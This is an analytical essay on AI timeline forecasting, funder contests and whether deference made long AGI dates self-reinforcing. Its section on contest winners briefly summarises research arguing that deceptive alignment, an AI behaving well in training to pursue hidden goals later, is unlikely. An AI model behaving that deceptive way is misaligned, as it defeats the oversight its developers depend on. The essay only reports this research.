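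Some readers doubted that any essay could succeed. Three academic economists had already reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and two thought such growth very unlikely. One put the probability at about zero. A reader asked why those reviews had made so little difference, since potential entrants needed to know what kind of criticism might work. Others replied that the critical reviewers had relied partly on intuition and had acknowledged that they could be wrong. People who expected AI sooner likewise didn't know which step in Beckstead's reasoning they needed to attack.

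The contest was due to close on December 23, but by then FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned. Beckstead wrote in a personal update that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraged entrants to send their work to Open Philanthropy. So nobody knows whether a winning essay would have moved hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest that November, partly so that the effort people had put into their Future Fund entries would not be wasted. It described this as a new contest, with different judges and less money. The prizes totaled $225,000, which was 15% of a single top prize from the Future Fund. Essays could be up to eight months old, so anything written since the first contest opened was eligible.

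Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges would base 67% of their decision on how far an essay changed their beliefs and 33% on how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two numbers for which the Future Fund had offered $500,000. The judges therefore already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had said would transform its giving. For existential catastrophe, their estimates ranged from about 5% to 50%.

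David Thorstad, who commented on the announcement, wanted a broader panel because people who share a worldview tend to reinforce one another's mistakes. Another commenter replied that only Open Philanthropy could judge what had informed Open Philanthropy. That is a fair answer if the aim is to improve one funder's decisions, but it doesn't help much if everyone there has the same blind spot. The Future Fund's superforecasters were a decent compromise, but the second contest had no similar group.

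### Who won?

Jason Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 submissions. Only one was mainly about dates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. They used a standard formula:

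real interest rate = time discounting + σ × expected growth

Time discounting includes the chance of dying before you can spend your savings, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With a time discount of 1% and σ equal to 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

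Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety now. Their argument therefore leads to opposite advice for funders who trust the market and funders who trust their own shorter timelines.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputed the argument that AI abilities will suddenly jump ahead of the methods that keep AI safe. That argument compares AI training with human evolution, in which abilities took off quickly once people had culture. Pope argued that this happened because nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, so culture preserved an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost, and that AI developers don't waste computation on anything like that scale. Pope still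 thought a fast takeoff was possible, for instance if AI systems sped up AI research.

Wheaton argued in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that an AI system is very unlikely to behave well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later, because it would probably learn what its developers wanted before it acquired long-term goals of its own. If Wheaton is right, funders should reconsider their priorities both within AI safety and between AI and other causes.

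Zach Freitas-Groff compared advanced AI with earlier cases such as new species, inventions and product defects. Averages across these comparisons put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 at roughly 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method, and the share of the world's resources that AI would control at around 16% to 26%. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each input affects an estimate of AI risk.

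| Winner | Prize | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | $50,000 | Later dates, unless markets are wrong |
| Pope | $50,000 | Lower risk |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Lower risk of extinction, but a large role for AI |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Lower risk, for one way of training AI |
| Bates | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Bates is the hardest to classify because allowing for uncertainty can move an estimate either way. But the organizer later described the winners as more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, which supports grouping Bates with the other winners. No winner argued mainly for earlier dates or higher risk.

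Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. This award also went to work that was less alarming than the staff's own views, since the superforecasters had expected slower progress and less danger.

### Did the judges change their minds?

The funders changed their minds a little at most. Schukraft told readers, "I wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton", and added that staff held a range of opinions and other employees might have picked different winners. The judges sometimes liked an essay for its clear argument, even though they rejected its conclusion.

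Readers asked which estimates had changed and which arguments had changed them, but the winners' announcement didn't include this information. The omission mattered because a winning essay might make five claims, and nobody outside the panel could tell which one had convinced the judges. One reader, commenting on Open Philanthropy's choices, was upset that the funder seemed to be growing less worried just as the danger became urgent. Schukraft's reply suggests that this reader misunderstood the result, a misunderstanding that two sentences in the announcement would have prevented.

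### Was the contest biased toward reassuring arguments?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy "predictably awarded all of the money" to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, when in his view timelines were actually shorter and risk higher. He believed the organization wanted to look open to criticism while signaling which kind it would welcome.

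He is right about where the money went, with the qualifications in the table. "Predictably" is harder to check, because he wrote this more than two years after the awards and pointed to no earlier prediction. Someone in the same discussion noted an equally plausible story, in which a cautious funder rewards extreme warnings to make its own views look moderate. If either result would have confirmed a story about bad motives, the actual result is weak evidence about the motives.

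It is also too early to say that reality has proved the essays wrong. Forecasts of AGI have moved earlier since 2023, which counts against the one essay about dates, but that essay's forecast was for 2043, which is a long way off. The other five were about risk, and nothing that has happened so far settles whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

Schukraft's defense was that the contest sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview, so skeptical winners were no surprise. That explains why the winners disagreed with Open Philanthropy, but not why they were skeptical rather than more alarmed. The judges' highest estimates were about 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 50% for catastrophe, so an essay that made a strong case for 80% on either question would also have challenged every judge.

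#### What else did people submit?

The judges had little choice if hardly anyone submitted a good essay arguing for earlier dates or higher risk. If three-quarters of the serious entries leaned toward later dates or lower risk, and the judges ignored direction, all six winners would lean that way about 18% of the time. If only half of the serious entries leaned that way, the chance would be under 2%.

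The public record suggests that entries argued in both directions. The EA Forum lists 19 essays under the contest's tag. Judging by their titles, five argue that the risk is high, four argue for lower risk or later dates, and the other ten have no obvious direction. But these 19 are only 14% of the submissions and include just one of the six winners, so they are a poor guide to the other 116.

EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) shows that people also wrote for the first contest arguing for both shorter and longer timelines. It lists Hobbhahn's case for earlier dates than Cotra's, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, and several essays that put AGI far away. All were recent enough for Open Philanthropy's contest, though the writers may not have entered them. Bates did enter an essay first posted for the Future Fund in October 2022.

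Novelty probably explains part of the result. By 2023 Yudkowsky and others had been publishing arguments for high risk for years, and the judges had presumably read many of them. One person who thought the evidence for earlier dates and higher risk was decisive told Beckstead that an entry would consist almost entirely of pointers to other people's arguments. An essay like that could be correct and still lose a contest for new considerations. A different panel had shown similar tastes when it awarded a prize in a separate criticism contest to a review giving reasons to doubt Cotra's model.

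However, rewarding novelty can skew which arguments win. If the strongest arguments for early arrival were already well known, a contest for new ones would mostly attract replies to them. The winners would then look like evidence for later dates and lower risk, even if the judges had weighed every essay fairly. Outside judges might not have fixed this, because the obvious candidates were superforecasters, who tended to be more skeptical than Open Philanthropy's own staff.

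The contest is also limited evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. One participant in the later discussion thought Open Philanthropy would not have held it if FTX had survived, and had the impression that its staff weren't excited by the entries.

### Did any grants follow?

The only grants clearly linked to either contest are the prizes. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the $225,000 in prize money in August 2023 and mentions no change to other funding. Wheaton's essay had called for new priorities, but Open Philanthropy announced none when it awarded the prize.

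The Forecasting Research Institute won a $75,000 prize. In December 2022, three months before the contest opened, Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants to the institute totaling $6.3 million over three years.

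## Did long median dates reinforce themselves?

Long median dates probably did not reinforce themselves much. People around Open Philanthropy copied each other's AI timelines, and in 2022 they copied Cotra's most. But there is little evidence that Open Philanthropy treated repetitions of its own date as confirmation. People with no connection to Open Philanthropy also gave dates as late as Cotra's or later.

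A long median reinforces itself only if four things happen. First, the funder holds a long median. Second, other people adopt or report similar dates because the funder does. Third, the funder counts their agreement as independent evidence. Fourth, it then becomes more confident, or changes its mind more slowly, than it should. If only the first two happen, the funder has influenced people, perhaps harmfully, but their agreement hasn't reinforced its own view.

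Yudkowsky's account is mostly about the second step, though he thinks social pressure also affected the funder itself. In the EA Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he calls Open Philanthropy's staff very earnest, but says their mistake was not realizing how hard it is to form beliefs about AI timelines without being swayed by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He was replying to Cotton-Barratt, who had written that working at a big funder complicated the reports, but that this mattered much less than having anyone set out their reasoning in public.

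### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

Yudkowsky thinks grantees in any bureaucracy end up agreeing with their funders. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he suggests that this happens both because funders select researchers who agree with them and because researchers know "where their bread is buttered". He doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Shah remembers Open Philanthropy trying to prevent this. While working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues had strong opinions and wouldn't adopt anyone else's.

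Yudkowsky recalls staff doing the opposite and telling him which views would control MIRI's funding. Both accounts could be accurate, since different staff may have behaved differently. Staff silence also gave grantees only limited protection from pressure to agree, because after September 2020 anyone could read Cotra's draft and treat it as the best available guess at the funder's opinion. One critic has argued that Open Philanthropy explained its grants so rarely that applicants had to guess its tastes, and that people will conform to a powerful funder even on subjects it never raises. Someone else who knew those circles in 2022 said this did not match their experience of how people treated timelines.

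Forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for are a better test than people's memories. If its funding had moved forecasters toward its own view, the superforecasters should have expected fast progress in the 2020s, as Cotra did. Instead, they expected the largest training runs to cost a small fraction of what she predicted. A participant in the 2025 discussion made this point after Yudkowsky cited a forecast that gave AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The participant checked the tournament report and found that it implied at least 5%. Paul Christiano, who was close to Open Philanthropy, had said 8%, and Yudkowsky had said 16%. Forecasters trying to please the funder should have given a figure near Christiano's or higher.

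Yudkowsky answered that the superforecasters might have sensed that the funder would welcome being told its dates were too early. This makes his theory hard to test, because it now explains both forecasters who agree with the funder and those who give later dates. But he conceded that he should move somewhat toward thinking that the superforecasters had honestly made a terrible forecast.

Researchers who knew each other well also disagreed enormously. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, gives three medians for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely:

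| Forecaster | Employer in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years away |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 years away |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 years away |

Each of the three people in the table had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Erdil's median differed greatly from the funder's, which suggests he wasn't copying it. The table fits selection slightly better, since Erdil had the longest median and worked for an organization that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. But three people are far too few to show a pattern. A proper test would need the dates held by successful and unsuccessful applicants, which Open Philanthropy has not published.

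### How five people become one source

People can adopt a funder's median date even if they don't want its money. Shah thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mainly because its staff had a reputation for thinking well. He saw others defer to Yudkowsky in the same way, and thought that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

In October 2022, Sam Clarke complained in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that people constantly exchanged AI timelines but rarely said where the dates came from. Clarke suspected that all of the dates came from about ten people and that everyone was treating everyone else's date as an independent judgment.

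Suppose that in 2020 five people each give 2050 as their estimate, and that the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If all five worked independently, averaging their estimates cuts the standard deviation to 20 ÷ √5, or about nine years, but if four of them copied the fifth, it is still 20 years.

| | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival by 2030 |
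|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent estimates | 2050 | 9 years | 1% |
| One estimate and four copies | 2050 | 20 years | 16% |

A funder that treats the copies as independent estimates will put the chance of arrival within ten years at 1% when it should be 16%. The median is 2050 either way, so comparing only medians won't reveal the mistake. If the original estimate came from the funder, it has also learned nothing from the other four.

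Most people fall somewhere between copying and working alone. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then:

number of independent estimates that n forecasters are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five forecasters give as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as just under two. Asking more people from the same circle therefore soon adds almost no information.

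One reader of Clarke's post had seen an extreme case. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI was about to pass some threshold of ability, because smart people they trusted were saying so. When the reader asked, a couple of those trusted people said the claim had come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. So a dozen people can all rely on one source and still be correct, but nobody who heard them could have told how much evidence they had.

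It is also hard to notice yourself deferring. Another reader pointed out that when someone gives you technical reasons for a date, you may think you are judging the reasons when you are trusting the person. People also pass on only the arguments they find convincing.

#### Whom did people copy?

Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related online forum, in October 2022. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Few respondents named the surveys of machine learning researchers.

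This is the best evidence for the second step of the hypothesis. Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report together because their views rested on similar assumptions. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had all discussed the question with one another, and two of them worked for the same funder, so someone who named all three might have mistakenly thought they were balancing three independent opinions.

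The survey probably understates deference. Respondents may have liked to think of themselves as independent, and Clarke didn't define how much work someone had to do before a view counted as their own. One reader of the results admitted that even their own opinions owed a lot to hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo said five to seven years. The respondents had also chosen to take part, so they don't represent everyone who worked on AI safety.

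But Cotra had already moved her median from 2050 to 2040 that August, so deferring to her no longer meant believing in 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the EA Forum within a day or so, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The first commenter wanted the headline to mention her roughly 15% chance by 2030, so that readers wouldn't think they were safe until 2040. Respondents also deferred to Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, who both expected AI much sooner. Deference was therefore spreading both late and early dates.

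### Did the modelers stop when the answer looked respectable?

A forecaster can conform without copying anyone's number, because they are more likely to recheck a model's inputs when its answer seems absurd than when it seems reasonable.

A commenter on Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's biological anchors report thought that social pressure might have more or less settled the report's conclusion in advance. In this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, other inputs would have shifted to keep the date sensible. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty.

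Alexander said that looking into the report had made him believe this less. Cotra had relied on the only study of its kind, so she couldn't easily have chosen a much faster rate of algorithmic progress, and even rounding the rate up would have left her date too late. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five reasons for moving her date earlier, none of which was simply a faster rate, and that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in other ways.

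The commenter is right that the modeler's choices could change the forecast substantially. Cotra's decision to discount the image-recognition data shifted the date by about eight years in the simple calculation given earlier. But she explained that decision, and the fact that she could adjust the model isn't evidence that she did so to please anyone. The commenter conceded that the social pressure theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

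If researchers had been drawn toward an acceptable answer near 2050, the commissioned reports should have clustered there, but they did not. Cotra's model gave 2052, Davidson's 2021 report gave a date after 2100, and his 2023 model gave 2043. Cotra's median later moved away from Karnofsky's 2060 instead of toward it. The dates are still consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which anything more than about 15 years away was acceptable and anything closer was not, because none of them was closer than that when it was published.

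#### Kokotajlo's 2030

Kokotajlo put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He differed from Cotra most on how much computation transformative AI would need, and thought her range was much too high. He wrote an essay about what developers could build with a trillion times more computation, so that people could argue about that requirement without having read her report.

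In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo nevertheless called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a climate model, and other methods to extending a line on a temperature chart. He thought that everyone should derive their timelines from a variation on her model, and that averaging its answer with those from weaker methods was a mistake.

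Yudkowsky asked why people didn't just admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo thought the model had changed his intuitions more than they had changed the model, but said intuitions still played a central role in his forecasts.

Open Philanthropy published a spreadsheet that let readers arrive at a date 20 years different from its own, and at least one reader did so and told others. A difference that large makes the model less reliable for estimating timelines, but it also counts against the hypothesis that long median dates reinforced themselves.

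The shared structure is a subtler problem. If everyone had followed Kokotajlo's advice, they would have disagreed about the date but agreed that computation was the right thing to count. An error in that assumption would have affected all their forecasts, and the wide spread of dates would have made the forecasts look more independent than they were. Kokotajlo considers his later work built on Cotra's, though another participant in the 2025 discussion thought it obviously wasn't.

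### What did people keep to themselves?

The hosts of the confidential 2018 talk took short timelines seriously but feared drawing more people into building AI, which suggests another way public estimates could skew late. Suppose five advisers have a median of 2030 and five have a median of 2050. If the first five stay silent, outsiders see only 2050, which is 10 years later than the average private median, even though nobody has changed their mind or copied anyone.

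A second possible reason for the silence was that researchers didn't want to speed up AI. One safety researcher guessed that most researchers with short timelines saw many easy improvements left to make in algorithms but avoided discussing the details. If so, funders were hearing least about algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be the input Cotra had underestimated most.

Some of the people with short timelines also never gave a number that others could use. Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had disagreed with him in the right direction and been as specific. Yudkowsky's clearest public statement was an even-odds bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and he had said the bet wasn't very serious. Yudkowsky defends not giving a number, arguing that "I don't know" is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". It may be a better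 forecast, but a newcomer who wanted a date to plan around could find one in Cotra's report and not in Yudkowsky's writing.

These silences could easily have made long medians more popular than they deserved to be. They are weaker evidence of a loop, because the hosts of the 2018 talk were reportedly close to Open Philanthropy, which may have known about their short timelines when the public didn't. One participant wished that people with secret beliefs would publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that reveals nothing about a text but can later prove its author had written it. Without something like this, nobody can check how common such private views were.

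### When can a funder ignore the people with the earliest dates?

People who expect AI soon are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so a funder has a good reason to discount what safety researchers say about dates. Suppose that 20% of all AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that these people are three times as likely as the rest to go into safety. They will make up about 43% of safety researchers:

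(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.43

A funder who talked only to safety researchers would think that the view was twice as common as it is.

One comment on Davidson's 2023 model complained that funders took this too far. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times as long as the typical safety researcher's. The commenter thought most safety researchers would have put the computation needed for AGI between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, while Davidson's central assumption was 10³⁶. The commenter also suspected that funders treated Cotra's weights on the anchors as a justified default, when they were a judgment call.

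This was one person's impression, and no survey supported it, but it describes the mechanism closest to a real feedback loop. A funder who dismisses every early date as a product of self-selection and accepts every late one as sober judgment can become more convinced of a late date after hearing any mixture of opinions.

A funder who discounts forecasts for bias should discount late dates as well as early ones. As one reply pointed out, people outside the field have their own reasons to give late dates, such as not wanting to sound like a crackpot. Funders might also prefer people who sound moderate. Nobody has measured these biases, so a funder can't find the right correction by arguing about them. It would do better to ask safety researchers for their reasons and judge those.

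The commenter also made a sensible suggestion that Open Philanthropy find out exactly where it and the researchers disagreed, and meanwhile spend part of its budget as though the researchers were right. According to Shlegeris and Karnofsky, it was already spending some of its budget in roughly that way.

### Did Open Philanthropy count agreement as confirmation?

This step would turn influence into a loop, and it has the least evidence. Karnofsky said that his trust in other people's views influenced his own timeline more than Cotra's method did. If those people had taken their dates from Cotra, he was counting her estimate twice. But MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report suggested, so listening to them should have moved Karnofsky's date earlier.

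The published inputs to his 2021 summary didn't agree well enough to confirm one another. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares how he summarized each source with the reviewers' own reading:

| Source | Karnofsky, by 2036 | Reviewers, by 2036 | Karnofsky, by 2100 | Reviewers, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | 25% | About 70% | 69% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | 18% | About 80% | 80% |

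Davidson's 2021 report gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A funder looking for reassurance would have struggled to find it in three sources whose estimates for 2100 ranged from 20% to 80%.

The reviewers thought Karnofsky had essentially read the reports correctly. Still, both of his figures for 2036 are lower than those in the reports and closer to the "at least 10%" he had held since 2016. His existing beliefs may have partly shaped how he read the evidence. That is an ordinary bias, and it could occur without anyone else copying him.

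Double counting should also have made Karnofsky's forecast narrower. In 2021 it was extremely wide, with at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a one-in-three chance of none before 2100. We would expect a forecast that wide from someone who thought they had very little evidence.

The reports do share inputs, so any agreement between them is worth less than agreement between strangers.

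### The report that pointed the other way

Davidson had Open Philanthropy's next big forecast, a compute-centric model, working in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He had an essentially final report well before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, but did not announce the draft until January 23, 2023, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023).

The report was long delayed because Open Philanthropy's investigations usually took more than a year. A cynic might say instead that Open Philanthropy held it back until short timelines became respectable, but Shah, who had seen how the team worked, thought the bureaucracy was too dysfunctional to do that. In under eight weeks, its leaders would have had to notice that people no longer scoffed at early dates, change the strategy, tell the staff, revive a suppressed report, polish it and get it approved by the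 communications team.

Davidson also worked openly. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* confirms that Epoch coded the model and ran its simulations. In the acknowledgments of *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, for introducing many of the core ideas, and Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI for feedback. The last three thought the organization's date was much too late, and an organization trying to protect that date is unlikely to have sent them the draft.

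The year of review did have a drawback. From December 2021, people inside Open Philanthropy had a model that pointed to earlier dates, while outsiders had only Cotra's published date of 2050 until she revised it eight months later. Anyone who deferred to that date in the meantime was relying on a view Cotra was already giving up.

### A loop or a shared mistake?

Many people can give similar dates because they copy one another, or because they separately make the same mistake. Suppose that the long medians were a mistake, which isn't settled yet. The two explanations predict different things:

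| | If the funder's date reinforced itself | If people shared a mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no link to the funder | No reason to give the same late dates | Dates as late as the funder's | Dates as late or later |
| Spread of dates among people in contact | Shrinks over time | No particular change | 4 to 40 years in late 2023 |
| The funder's confidence | Rises | No particular change | "At least 10%" by 2036 in both 2016 and 2021 |
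| Who moves earlier first | Outsiders | Whoever sees the evidence first | Cotra, before ChatGPT; surveyed researchers, after it |

The first row is the most important because AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so they can't have copied it. Their combined forecast for HLMI was 2061. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* combines the survey answers differently, giving proper weight to the question about full automation, and finds a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI before 2050 at 47%. The milestones differ, but the researchers clearly expected advanced AI later than the funder did.

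If anything, the funder may have taken its date from the survey. Karnofsky read the survey as giving a 50% chance by 2060, and his own 50% date was also 2060. A funder that borrows its date this way can be wrong, but its view won't make thousands of researchers who have never heard of it more confident in that date.

Forecasters can make the same mistake without coordinating or even having much contact. Steinhardt's forecasters, whom Open Philanthropy paid for, badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Progress also surprised some very good forecasters he had consulted who specialized in AI, though the better ones adjusted quickly after the first surprise. Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters had misapplied their usually reliable rule that nothing much ever happens. In 2020, anyone who wanted to know how quickly algorithms were improving had to start from the same one or two studies.

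Repeating Ord's exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute could have provided a much better test. In 2017 the middle of his colleagues' medians was 2034. If most of the same people had moved toward 2050 in new curves drawn in 2021, that would have been good evidence that Cotra's report was pulling people later, while medians still near 2034 would have been good evidence against it. Ord doesn't mention a repeat. Even the original exercise wasn't free of influence, since five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035. Participants couldn't see each other's curves, but they had eaten lunch together for years and had probably discussed the subject.

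A funder can reduce copying by hiding its own estimate, asking people for theirs before they talk to each other, and finding out whom they rely on. These steps don't correct a shared mistake, which requires better measurements. Open Philanthropy's secrecy with Shah addressed copying, but the bigger problem was probably an inaccurate estimate of algorithmic progress, which nobody had the data to correct.

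### Are short dates now spreading the same way?

Belief in early dates has spread socially before. MacAskill remembers a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading researchers argued for five-year timelines just as DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero were beating the best players of Go and chess. He now thinks the researchers were remarkably right about the importance of larger models but predicted much too early a date.

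Some of the same habits persist today. Cotra, the person others deferred to most in 2022, has since written that she defers heavily on AI timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She reasoned, sensibly, that they understood the arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest systems. But because her view draws on theirs, agreement between Cotra and Redwood is weaker evidence than it might seem.

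Many forecasters also rely on the same measurement, METR's estimate of an AI system's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system can complete half the time. Shah names this work as one of his two main influences. The AI Futures Project used it to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need to reach that point, or whether any finite one would be enough.

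Headline dates are another problem. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as one plausible outcome. One of its forecasters had a median of 2031 for AGI when it came out, so a reader who remembered only the title would have repeated a date four years earlier than that forecaster's median. The authors had voted on the name, and Kokotajlo had come to think it should include "27", but with hindsight he preferred *What Superintelligence Looks Like*.

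However, recent forecasts have moved in both directions, which you wouldn't expect if people were only copying each other's early dates. The same *AI 2027* forecaster's median was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 that July, after the team corrected its model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved back toward earlier dates, after new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then their successors, beat expectations.

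Some forecasters also try to limit the copying. In a note under *Broad timelines*, one says they usually state something close to their independent view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would widen this forecaster's range and move the median later, so at least in this case, deference didn't produce the early date.

Early medians have not become universal either. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave dates around the 2050s. People who follow AI safety closely could be hearing 2030 from many sources while most experts elsewhere believe something quite different, much as the people in 2018 kept hearing about Hassabis's prediction.

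Forecasters now get new evidence every few months, whereas Cotra had one study of image classifiers. This makes a mistaken date harder to sustain, as long as the tests are hard enough to tell successive models apart. If METR's tasks become too easy for that, several of the best-known forecasts will lose the same source of correction.
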